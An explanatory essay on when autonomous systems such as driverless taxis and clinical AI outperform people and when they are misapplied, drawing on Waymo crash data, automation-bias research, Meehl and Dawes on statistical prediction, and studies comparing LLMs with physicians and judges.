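# When autonomous AI systems outperform people, and when they are misapplied

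## What "outperforming" and "misapplication" mean

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance on surface streets. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The two reports are compatible because they concern different roads and different measures of safety.

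Autonomous machines now drive taxis, run trains and read medical images, and they do some of this work better than people. Each such finding comes from a test on particular cases against particular people, and it holds for the role the machine had in that test. Misapplication means using a system when nobody has shown how it performs under those conditions, on that population, at that task, in that role or with that authority. Disuse means leaving a system idle where it would do better than a person. In medicine and transport, either mistake can cause deaths.

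### The basic terms

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. A dishwasher meets that definition. Autonomy is narrower. An autonomous system carries out a task, including its moment-to-moment decisions, without a person approving each action. Examples include a driverless taxi and a program that examines photographs of the retina and refers patients to an eye clinic before any doctor sees the images. A program that circles suspicious spots for a radiologist, who then decides, is not autonomous in this sense, even if it is highly accurate.

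*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors measure something, such as air pressure, and software derives something more abstract from it, such as altitude. The measured and derived properties together make up the system's model of the world. The system then chooses a course of action and carries it out, which changes the surroundings, and the loop starts again. The model may be false, as when a camera misses a pedestrian, or the decision may be bad even though the model is right. McDermid and colleagues use a separate safety analysis for each of these failures.

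The Docklands Light Railway in London is an early and successful example of autonomy, but physical barriers control access to its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. McDermid and colleagues address the difficulty of open settings, where a system perceives only part of what matters and nobody can write the goal down in full. A person who sets out to drive from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, whereas a machine's developers have to supply them, either directly or through its training data.

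One answer is to fence the task in. An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. For a driverless car it might name certain cities, types of road, speeds and weather. For a retinal program it might name adults with diabetes, with no earlier diagnosis of eye disease, whose photographs come from one model of camera. (McDermid and colleagues prefer "operational domain model", so as to cover more than cars.)

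The limits of an autonomous system's operating domain are set on paper, and the system has to cope when it reaches them. Three Waymo cars entered coned-off freeway lanes three days after the company changed its operating scope to reduce their exposure to such closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a system always stays inside its domain, so they want the safety argument to cover operation outside it too, particularly where handing control back to a person is not feasible.

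Standalone performance is how well the machine does with no human correcting its output. In driving, that means miles with nobody at the wheel, not miles with a test driver ready to brake. In medicine, it might mean a program's score, with no radiologist changing its answers, on old mammograms for which later biopsies have settled who had cancer. The human benchmark is the measured human performance to which the machine is compared, such as the crash rate of drivers in the same counties or the original verdicts of the radiologists who read those mammograms. This measurement has errors and gaps of its own, which can create the appearance of an advantage or hide a real one.

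### What "the machine beats the human" leaves out

A claim that a machine outperforms humans is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the conditions, the humans used for comparison, the measure of success, and who may intervene. Waymo's figure is a good example to check against this list because the company explains its choices at length.

A comparison of a self-driving car with a taxi driver covers only driving, not other parts of the driver's job, such as helping a frail passenger to the door. Similarly, finding signs of cancer on a mammogram is only part of a radiologist's job, so a program that does it better outperforms radiologists only at that task.

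The 82% figure covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo left freeways out of the human benchmark because its cars had driven few miles on them, and it notes that none of its current cities gets much snow. So the figure doesn't measure how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways or in snow.

The human drivers in this comparison are everyone who drives in the areas where Waymo operates, including people who are drunk, tired or distracted. This is the right comparison for measuring how the cars change the existing level of danger. Judging whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person requires a different one. Waymo has tested its system's collision avoidance against a model of such a driver, but it cannot readily produce a matching crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The choice of comparison also matters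 in medicine. A program may do better than a general practitioner and worse than a specialist, and in a clinic with no radiologist, the realistic alternative may be that nobody reads the image.

Whether a system outperforms people can depend on the measure. In the opening case, Waymo says that the freeway encounters that led to the California order caused no collisions or injuries. If so, an injury-crash rate would not have counted them even if it had covered freeways, but a road worker standing behind the cones would still want to know about them. Similarly, developers can make a mammography program find more cancers by setting it to flag more women, but more healthy women will then have further tests. Whether the program outperforms the radiologist depends on how one weighs those extra tests against the extra cancers found.

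Finally, a person may be able to intervene. Waymo's cars can contact a human agent for information in unusual situations, and the company credits this with helping it to expand safely. It adds that an outside audit still found the cars autonomous. That description seems fair, because the agent does not approve each manoeuvre. But the crash record covers only cars that had this help available, not the same software without it. The FAA standard asks designers to let the user override the system manually. It also asks them to keep the user informed of the system's mode and any failure, because the user would otherwise hardly know when to override.

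With all five named, the claim is roughly that on surface streets in five largely snow-free areas, Waymo's cars, with remote staff on call, had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average local driver. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

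In 1997 the researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an anonymous online summary of their article, outlines the four categories.

Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. It depends on workload, perceived risk and, above all, trust. People tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than their own skill. Parasuraman and Riley held that people differ so much in their use of automation that any one operator's choice is hard to predict.

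Misuse is over-reliance on a machine. Its best-known form is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Even people who know a product well can over-rely on it. The paper quotes a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted to missing exits with Autopilot engaged because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Misuse also does not require sophisticated AI. The paper's examples include the British Post Office scandal, in which managers believed a faulty accounting system over the 736 sub-postmasters it wrongly implicated.

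Disuse means neglecting automation, and false alarms are its main cause. If a dangerous condition is present in one case in a thousand, an alarm that catches every real instance but also sounds in 5% of harmless cases will sound about 51 times in a thousand cases. About 50 of those alarms will be false, so an operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 98% of the times it sounds. Parasuraman and Riley proposed setting an alarm's threshold with the rarity of the condition in mind, or having the alarm convey degrees of danger.

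Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function for technical or economic reasons without considering what that leaves the operator to do. This shifts human error from operators to designers and managers. The summary describes a transit company whose policy barred train operators from taking manual control in bad weather, which contributed to a collision. Abuse also leads to operator errors, because people who only monitor a system tend to over-rely on it.

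In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) adopted the terms misuse and disuse for operators' two opposite failings. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* traces both to the same three causes. Operators may not notice that they can choose between machine and manual control, they may misjudge how well each would do, or they may knowingly pick the worse option. Better figures on performance can correct a misjudgement, but they will probably do little for an operator who doesn't notice the choice or who knowingly picks the worse option.

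### Five mismatches

The 1997 scheme assumes that there is an operator. An empty taxi on a freeway has none, and the people who decided to send it there are nowhere near the controls. "Abuse" comes closest, but it concerns what automation does to the operator's job. Misapplication is a matter of whether the use matches the evidence, and the match can fail in five ways:

- Wrong conditions: a company sends a car with a good record on city streets onto a freeway with lane closures.
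- Wrong population or site: a care home installs a robot whose makers assessed it for a factory.
- Wrong task or target: a hospital uses a program that predicts next year's costs to pick out the sickest patients.
- Wrong division of work between human and machine: a driver reads email in a car whose assistance system needs constant supervision.
- Wider access or authority than was tested: a hospital lets a program that it tested on drafting prescriptions send them straight to the pharmacy.

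The robot example comes from McDermid and colleagues, who point out that the machine may be physically identical in both places while the hazards and precautions differ. Changed conditions and changed populations are both forms of distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it processes in use. Such a shift usually lowers accuracy, so someone who keeps checking the output may notice it. A wrong target is harder to catch. Even if the cost program keeps predicting costs very well, the hospital will miss sick people whose costs are low because they rarely see a doctor.

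McDermid and colleagues think that sharing control between a driver and a car may be riskier than full autonomy, because people supervise machines poorly and the handover is difficult. This shared control occurs at around levels 2 and 3 of the 0-to-5 scale engineers use to grade driving automation. At level 2 the human is still driving, even with feet off the pedals, while at levels 4 and 5 the car never needs the human to take over. Marketing can increase the risk. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers by calling its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", as reported in SCVNews' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law With 'Autopilot' Terms*.

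Giving an AI system more authority can cause harm even if its error rate doesn't change. If one in a thousand of the prescriptions it drafts contains a dangerous dose, a pharmacist or doctor who reads the drafts may catch it. If the system sends orders without that review, the dangerous dose goes to a patient.

Disuse is the opposite mistake, and the two can be compared by counting avoidable harmful errors. Suppose people make *h* harmful errors per thousand cases and the machine makes *m*. Over *N* thousand cases, keeping the machine out causes (*h* − *m*) × *N* avoidable errors if *m* is smaller, and putting it in causes (*m* − *h*) × *N* if *m* is larger. Both rates change with the setting, and not necessarily together. Darkness may hinder a driver's eyes more than a laser sensor, while the software may misinterpret displaced cones that a driver understands at a glance. A comparison made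 in one setting therefore doesn't even show which mistake is the risk in another. Disuse is also much harder to notice, because nobody investigates a crash on the ground that a machine would have avoided it. California's DMV at least tried to avoid both mistakes when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep driving on surface streets, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) noted.

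### What different kinds of evidence can show

Kinds of evidence differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Theory can explain why a machine ought to do well at a task, but not how well a given product does it. In a controlled test, the machine and the people judge the same cases, so the comparison is clean, but someone had to select the cases and no patient depends on the answers. External validation tests the finished system on data from another place or time. It shows whether the system is still accurate there, but not what doctors will do with the output. A randomised trial can show that, since chance alone decides which patients get the new arrangement. However, trials are slow, and the developer may have replaced the software before the results appear. Experiments with human overseers isolate how a person improves or worsens the machine's work. Crash statistics come from real use on a scale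 that few trials could match, but nobody assigns journeys to drivers at random, and rare harms take a long time to measure. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough. Incident investigations can reconstruct a single failure almost minute by minute, but they cannot show how often failures happen because they only cover cases in which something went wrong.

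## Why machines should win some tasks and lose others

Machines should outperform people where people are inconsistent, slow or tired, but lose that advantage in cases their designers didn't prepare them for. Both arguments are older than modern AI. Psychologists worked out the first using only a regression equation, which multiplies each known fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results.

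### Consistency

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they are selected. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more accurate. Meehl was cautious about this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he often couldn't tell how skilled the experts were. The result has held up since, and a later meta-analysis of 136 studies found the experts more accurate in no more than 5% of them.

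In one of Meehl's studies, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The university's counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, did no better than the clerk, even though they had the same two numbers plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student.

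Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. In a study he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression equation that used the doctors' codings did predict survival.

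Random variation is one reason people can predict less accurately than formulas. Suppose a judge's ratings would correlate 0.50 with the outcome, where 1 is perfect prediction, if she always weighed the facts the same way. If half the variance in her actual ratings comes from her mood, the order of the files and other accidents, the correlation falls to 0.50 × √0.5, or about 0.35. A formula with the same weights stays at 0.50 because it always gives the same answer to the same facts.

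Psychologists tested this idea by building a formula that imitated each judge and then checking whether the imitation predicted better than the judge did. Dawes also tried formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted, and formulas that weighted every fact equally. These are the correlations with the true outcome in his five examples:

| Prediction | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
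|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The imitations beat the judges every time, as the argument from consistency predicts, but consistency explains only part of the gain from moving to equal weights. Imitation supplied 0.17 of the 0.27 gain for the Illinois judges, but only 0.06 of the 0.29 gain for the faculty ratings. The rest came from dropping the judges' weights, which did no better on average than random ones.

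Dawes pointed out that critics, who usually object that the researchers picked poor experts, had had 25 years to find better ones. In the psychiatric study, only 5 of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat a properly fitted equation. He knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than the models built to imitate them (74% right against 72%). Even there, predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were 80% right.

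A formula can outperform people and still predict poorly. A university dean told Dawes that the formula's correlation of 0.4, against the committee's 0.2, was "twice nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, which is true, but 16% would still be too little for a prediction about whether brakes will work. Consistency is also a drawback when a fixed rule is wrong about some type of case, because it will be wrong about every case of that type, while the errors of a hundred different drivers or doctors vary somewhat from person to person.

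### Attention, speed and Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints its 11 statements. According to the list, machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment.

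The expected advantages of machines have held up well. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 13 metres each second, so braking one second later than a machine would adds about three car lengths to the stopping distance. A machine also doesn't get drunk or sleepy, and it can watch every direction at once. These advantages should be greatest over inattentive or impaired drivers and smallest over alert ones, and they don't help if the software fails to recognise the hazard.

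Much of the human side of the list is out of date. By 2011, according to de Winter and Dodou, machines already surpassed people at chess and, in some conditions, at face recognition and lip-reading. Machines can also perform induction through machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Whether people have better judgment is now in dispute too. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, says that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems, though it acknowledges that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. Improvisation is the hardest item to settle, because nobody can list in advance the situations that call for it.

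The 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, and in 1962 Fitts called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Once researchers understand how a person does something, he reasoned, they can in principle build a machine that does it as well or better. On that view, the tasks listed as human strengths were mostly those that engineers could not yet build machines to do in 1951, so the list is a poor guide to what people will always do better.

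### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the person then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have mattered in the data used to build it.

The broken-leg example is persuasive partly because a broken leg is easy to recognise. Experts who look for exceptions will find many that aren't real. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and 10 of its 100 errors are true broken-leg cases. An expert reverses all 10, but also reverses 90 others that merely look unusual. The formula was right in about 82 of those 90, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to about 84%. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overruling the formula helps only when it is wrong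 in more than half of the cases the expert overrules.

In one of Meehl's studies, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Those who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the result was only borderline significant. Using both methods does not avoid the problem, because they matter most when they disagree. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives an example from radiology, where the doctor had to choose between the software CheXpert's reading and the radiologist's when the two differed. Later experiments on human supervision test how well people make that choice.

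A driverless taxi has no expert on board to notice when unusual circumstances call for an exception to the usual rules. Most drivers can easily respond to a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but the car will do so only if its developers provided for it or its software generalises well enough from other situations.

### Shift and proxies

Distribution shift can make rare conditions common. Developers typically tune a system to minimise its average error over the training cases. If a condition occurs in one training case in 100,000, failing at it every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to the average, so tuning does little to correct the failure. The failure will also barely affect results on test cases from the same source. At a new site, however, the same condition might occur in one case in ten.

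Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls this weakness brittleness. A driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow infers the rest from experience, while vision software at the time often lost the lane. She also describes a crash between a driverless shuttle and a tractor-trailer that was slowly backing up. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back out of the way, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle could not drive in reverse and its software had no rule for the situation.

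Cummings expected the kind of negotiation that city traffic requires to stay beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future. Driverless taxis have since handled a great deal of city traffic, so machines can do more of this than she expected. She also objected to the standard remedy for failures, which is to collect more examples of each one, and that objection has held up better. Collecting examples fills only the gaps that somebody has noticed, and each new sensor or setting can create others.

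A system can also be right for a reason that holds only where it was trained. Imagine a hospital that X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves a small mark on the image. A program trained there to detect pneumonia could score well by detecting the mark. Testing it on new images from the same hospital would not expose the fault, because the sickest patients' images would still carry the mark. But at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the program would flag every patient.

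The argument from Meehl and Dawes has a gap when it is applied to programs that learn directly from images. In their studies, a person chose the facts and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes thought human expertise lay in this work. An image-learning program does this work too. The evidence that formulas combine facts better than people do therefore doesn't show that the program has picked the right facts.

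### What automation leaves to the person

Keeping a person on hand as a safeguard for the cases a machine can't manage is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part of the job.

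The operator also gets less practice. Someone who controls a process by hand every day can bring it smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that months of watching a screen can turn a skilled operator back into a novice. When the alarm sounds, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

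To take over, a person also needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver who looks up from a phone has only seconds. Telling people to keep watching won't solve this, because vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. And if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

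Fitts's report had made some of these points in 1951. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. Technology has become faster and more reliable since Bainbridge wrote, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review based on case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and how easily the system can be stopped. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight can't do that, so its crew need regular practice in a realistic simulator. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also wanted automatic systems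 to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until operators can no longer regain control.

### A break-even calculation

The following figures are hypothetical. Inside its operational design domain, a driverless car has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers have 4.0. Outside the domain, human drivers have 8 and the car has 40. If *p* is the share of miles outside the domain, the overall rates per million miles are:

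- human: 4.0(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = 4.0 + 4*p*
- machine: 0.7(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 0.7 + 39.3*p*

The two crash rates are equal when 3.3 = 35.3*p*, or when *p* is about 9%. If a larger share of miles falls outside the car's domain, the car is more dangerous overall, despite being nearly six times safer inside it. At 5%, the car's advantage shrinks from over 80% to 37% (2.7 crashes against 4.2), and three quarters of its crashes happen on the miles outside its domain.

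If the car instead drives only within its domain and a person drives the remaining miles, the combined rate becomes 0.7(1 − *p*) + 8*p*, which is lower than the all-human rate for any *p* below 100%. With 5% of miles outside the domain, the combined rate is about 1.1.

This assumes that the car always detects the limit. If it detects only a share *d* of the outside miles and drives the rest, the break-even point is *p* = 3.3/(3.3 + 32(1 − *d*)). That is 9% if the car detects none of them, 17% if it detects half and 51% if it detects 90%. In this example, a company could gain a great deal by making the car better at detecting the limit, even if its driving did not improve.

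Bad handovers can cancel the gain. If 5% of miles are outside the domain and each stretch outside it lasts two miles, a million miles contain 25,000 such stretches, each needing a handover. If every handover went perfectly, the arrangement would save 3.1 crashes compared with human driving throughout. One extra injury crash per 8,000 handovers would cancel that saving. At one per 16,000, handing over would be no better than letting the car drive on outside its domain. If the stretches lasted 20 miles instead, there would be a tenth as many handovers, so each could carry ten times the risk with the same overall result.

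Loss of practice matters less with these numbers. If it doubled the human rate outside the domain from 8 to 16, the combined rate would rise only from 1.1 to 1.5. So it matters a great deal when the system refuses. A taxi that declines a route before setting off avoids the handover, though the passenger has to travel some other way. A car that asks an inattentive driver to take over at speed incurs the full risk of a handover, and one that stops in a live lane creates a new hazard.

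### Where theory predicts a machine advantage

These arguments favour the machine when similar cases recur often. Dawes reported that an equation may need 15 or 20 observations for each fact it uses before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The outcome should also be measurable. Dawes gave the example of admitting graduate students for their eventual "professional self-actualization", which nobody could assess for at least 20 years. A formula can still combine grades and test scores, but nobody can show that it chooses better than an admissions committee.

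Feedback should come quickly, and the decision should not distort it. Dawes described a waiter who expects certain diners to tip badly, neglects them and so gets a small tip. Software trained on a lender's past loans has a similar problem, because the lender has no record of whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Finally, people need to be able to recognise the limits of the system's competence, preferably before it reaches them.

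Critics of Dawes objected that correlations don't show how serious different mistakes are. He replied that most social choices involve ranking candidates, and he challenged the critics to name a way of weighting mistakes that would favour the expert. His reply is reasonable for university admissions but weaker for driving. Missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for a plastic bag, and a machine that makes fewer errors overall than a human driver could still miss more pedestrians.

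Dawes also limited his claim to cases where the person and the formula have the same codable information. A doctor at the bedside may notice something that isn't in any record. The Minnesota counsellors' extra information did not improve their predictions, but they were predicting grades, and the same may not be true in an emergency ward.

The most basic objection comes from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who reject dividing tasks by who does them better. They call it a myth that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, because automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of human-machine teamwork don't tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. That is fair, but Dekker and Woods's objection still applies to the break-even calculation, which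 treats the human crash rate outside the domain as fixed even though handing the easier miles to a machine may change it.

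## Head-to-head tests under controlled conditions

A head-to-head test gives a person and a machine the same task and scores both against the same answers. Neither sees the other's work, so the test measures how well each does alone. Measuring how doctors perform with an AI system requires a different kind of experiment.

Testing a person and a program on the same cases prevents either from winning by getting easier ones. Only the cases that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap between their scores. Suppose a radiologist and a program each read 200 X-rays. Both are right on 140 and both are wrong on 20, while the program alone is right on 25 and the radiologist alone on 15. The program scores 82.5% and the radiologist 77.5%. If a coin toss had decided each of the 40 X-rays that only one of them got right, the program would still have won at least 25 of them about 8% of the time,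 so a five-point lead on 200 cases can be luck.

### Recorded cases

The easiest version of this test uses old records. Researchers remove the outcome from each record, give the rest to both the experts and the formula, and compare their predictions with what actually happened. The meta-analysis that confirmed Meehl's result, which the psychologist William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, pooled 136 such studies from medicine, psychology, education and other fields. The formula was clearly more accurate in a little under half of them, the two methods were about equally accurate in a similar number, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still more practical because a clerk can apply it in a minute.

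Doctors don't consider a missed disease and a false alarm equally bad, but overall accuracy counts them the same. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covered only diagnosis and counted the two errors separately. It compared doctors with prediction rules, which are short formulas that turn symptoms and test results into a score. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses than the doctors and classified more people as free of the disease in any comparison. Usually one error fell as the other rose, as happens when a mammography program is set to flag more women. The review included few studies, but it is a good reason not to apply Grove's average to diagnosis.

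Those formulas used a handful of coded facts. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read the whole case description, and in several recent tests they have done much better than doctors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with a clinical system called Doctorina and four general-purpose language models on 150 primary-care cases. The study scored the work-up (the tests and examinations proposed to find the cause) and the initial treatment from 0 to 100.

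| | Work-up | Initial treatment | Poor or very poor verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

Doctorina led the physicians by 22.6 points on both work-up (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 26.8) and treatment (16.9 to 28.2), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gap between the best and worst AI models on treatment, 23.7 points, was as large as Doctorina's lead over the doctors, and Gemini beat the doctors by only 1.7 points. A hospital that buys the cheapest model because it read that "AI outperforms physicians" may get little of the advantage. The researchers also called their scale exploratory, and the scores measure decisions about what to do next for the patient, not whether the diagnosis was right.

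Doctors have done better in some other tests. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), models matched or beat general practitioners on questions of factual knowledge but did worse overall on clinical cases. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, only matched one group of the doctors, and the other models scored below that group. The models did even worse at taking a medical history from a simulated patient. They are now well out of date, so the 2026 results may partly reflect progress, but the tasks also differ. A written case already contains the facts that somebody thought worth recording, and getting those facts from a patient is part of a doctor's skill.

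A small human sample can also make a comparison unreliable. *A Super-Learner with Large Language Models for Medical Emergency Advising* (2025) reports that a weighted vote of several language models got about 70% of diagnoses right on 420 emergency cases. Twelve experienced emergency physicians averaged 41%, but on only ten cases drawn at random from the same set. Ten cases can easily be harder than average. A system that is right 70% of the time would get five or fewer of ten random cases right about 15% of the time. The paper calls the physicians' figure a rough estimate, and scoring the combined system on the same ten cases would have made the comparison fairer. At least one of the models had the right answer in 85% of the cases, but a hospital could reach that figure only if it knew which model to believe each time.

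The choice of cases can determine whether models or people do better. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) compared models with six physicians on 60 real cases. The leading general models beat the physicians on most cases, while models built for traditional Chinese medicine rarely beat even one physician. Relative to the physicians, the models tended to do better on hard cases than on easy ones.

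Whether a model or a group of doctors scores higher can depend on how many of the test cases are hard. Suppose the model is right on 60% of hard cases and 85% of easy ones, while the doctors are right on 40% and 95%. If half the cases are hard, the model scores 72.5% and the doctors 67.5%. In a clinic where one case in ten is hard, the doctors score 89.5% and the model 82.5%. They are level when a third of the cases are hard. Researchers have good reason to choose difficult cases, since cases that everyone gets right reveal little, but the resulting scores can't be applied to a clinic where most patients have colds or sore backs. The same is true of scores from a test set in which half the patients have a disease that one in a hundred has in real life.

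The case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine* are a popular test because they are hard and well documented, but they are far outside what one doctor normally handles alone. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that AI systems significantly outperform individual physicians on them, but acknowledges that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range. Its researchers wondered whether a hospital team of generalists and specialists would be a better comparison, which depends on who would otherwise see the patient.

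The answers to published cases may have been in a language model's training data. Removing the patient's name does not prevent the model from matching a famous case to its answer, because an unusual combination of symptoms is enough to identify it. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on cases published after its training data ends. A clear drop in the score would suggest that the model had memorized some of the earlier answers.

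### Bail and the missing outcomes

In the tests above, researchers could look up the right answer regardless of what the person or the system had said. Sometimes the human decision prevents anyone from learning the right answer. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, when they compared judges with an algorithm that predicts how defendants will behave before trial.

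After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail. The decision is supposed to depend on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would fail to return to court or commit another crime. Court records show what released defendants did, but nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. So when an algorithm would jail someone the judge released, researchers can check whether that would have prevented a missed hearing or a new crime. They can't check whether it would have been a mistake to release someone the judge jailed.

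One way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record. But judges also see things that aren't in the file. Suppose two young men have identical records, but one arrives with his family and a letter from his employer, while the other threatens a witness in the corridor. The judge releases the first, who comes back to court, and jails the second. An algorithm trained on released defendants then classifies young men with this record as safe and recommends releasing the second man too. Because the evaluation assumes he would have behaved like the first, it counts his release as a reduction in jailing with no added harm.

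Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one should see similar mixes of defendants. Here is how the method works with made-up numbers:

1. A lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900. Of these, 150 later miss their court date.
2. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 800, of whom 120 miss their court date.
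3. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and let the algorithm jail the 100 it considers riskiest, so that 800 remain free, as under the strict judge.
4. If 50 of those 100 had in fact missed court, the algorithm's 800 include 100 who did, against the strict judge's 120.

Every outcome in this calculation is known, because the lenient judge released all 900 people. The algorithm releases as many people as the strict judge, with 20 fewer missed court dates. But the method can only make a lenient judge stricter. The 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, so the method doesn't test whether the algorithm could safely release any of them. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using information that isn't in the file.

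The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation using New York City records, in which the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so these figures depend more on assumptions than the comparison between judges does, and are better read as an upper range than as a forecast.

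A judge might also look like a poor predictor of missed court dates because they care more about violent crime or racial inequality. The researchers therefore checked other outcomes, and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded from it that a key problem was that judges "respond to 'noise' as if it were signal". This fits Meehl's and Dawes's findings about inconsistency, although here the judges' extra information seems to have made their decisions somewhat worse.

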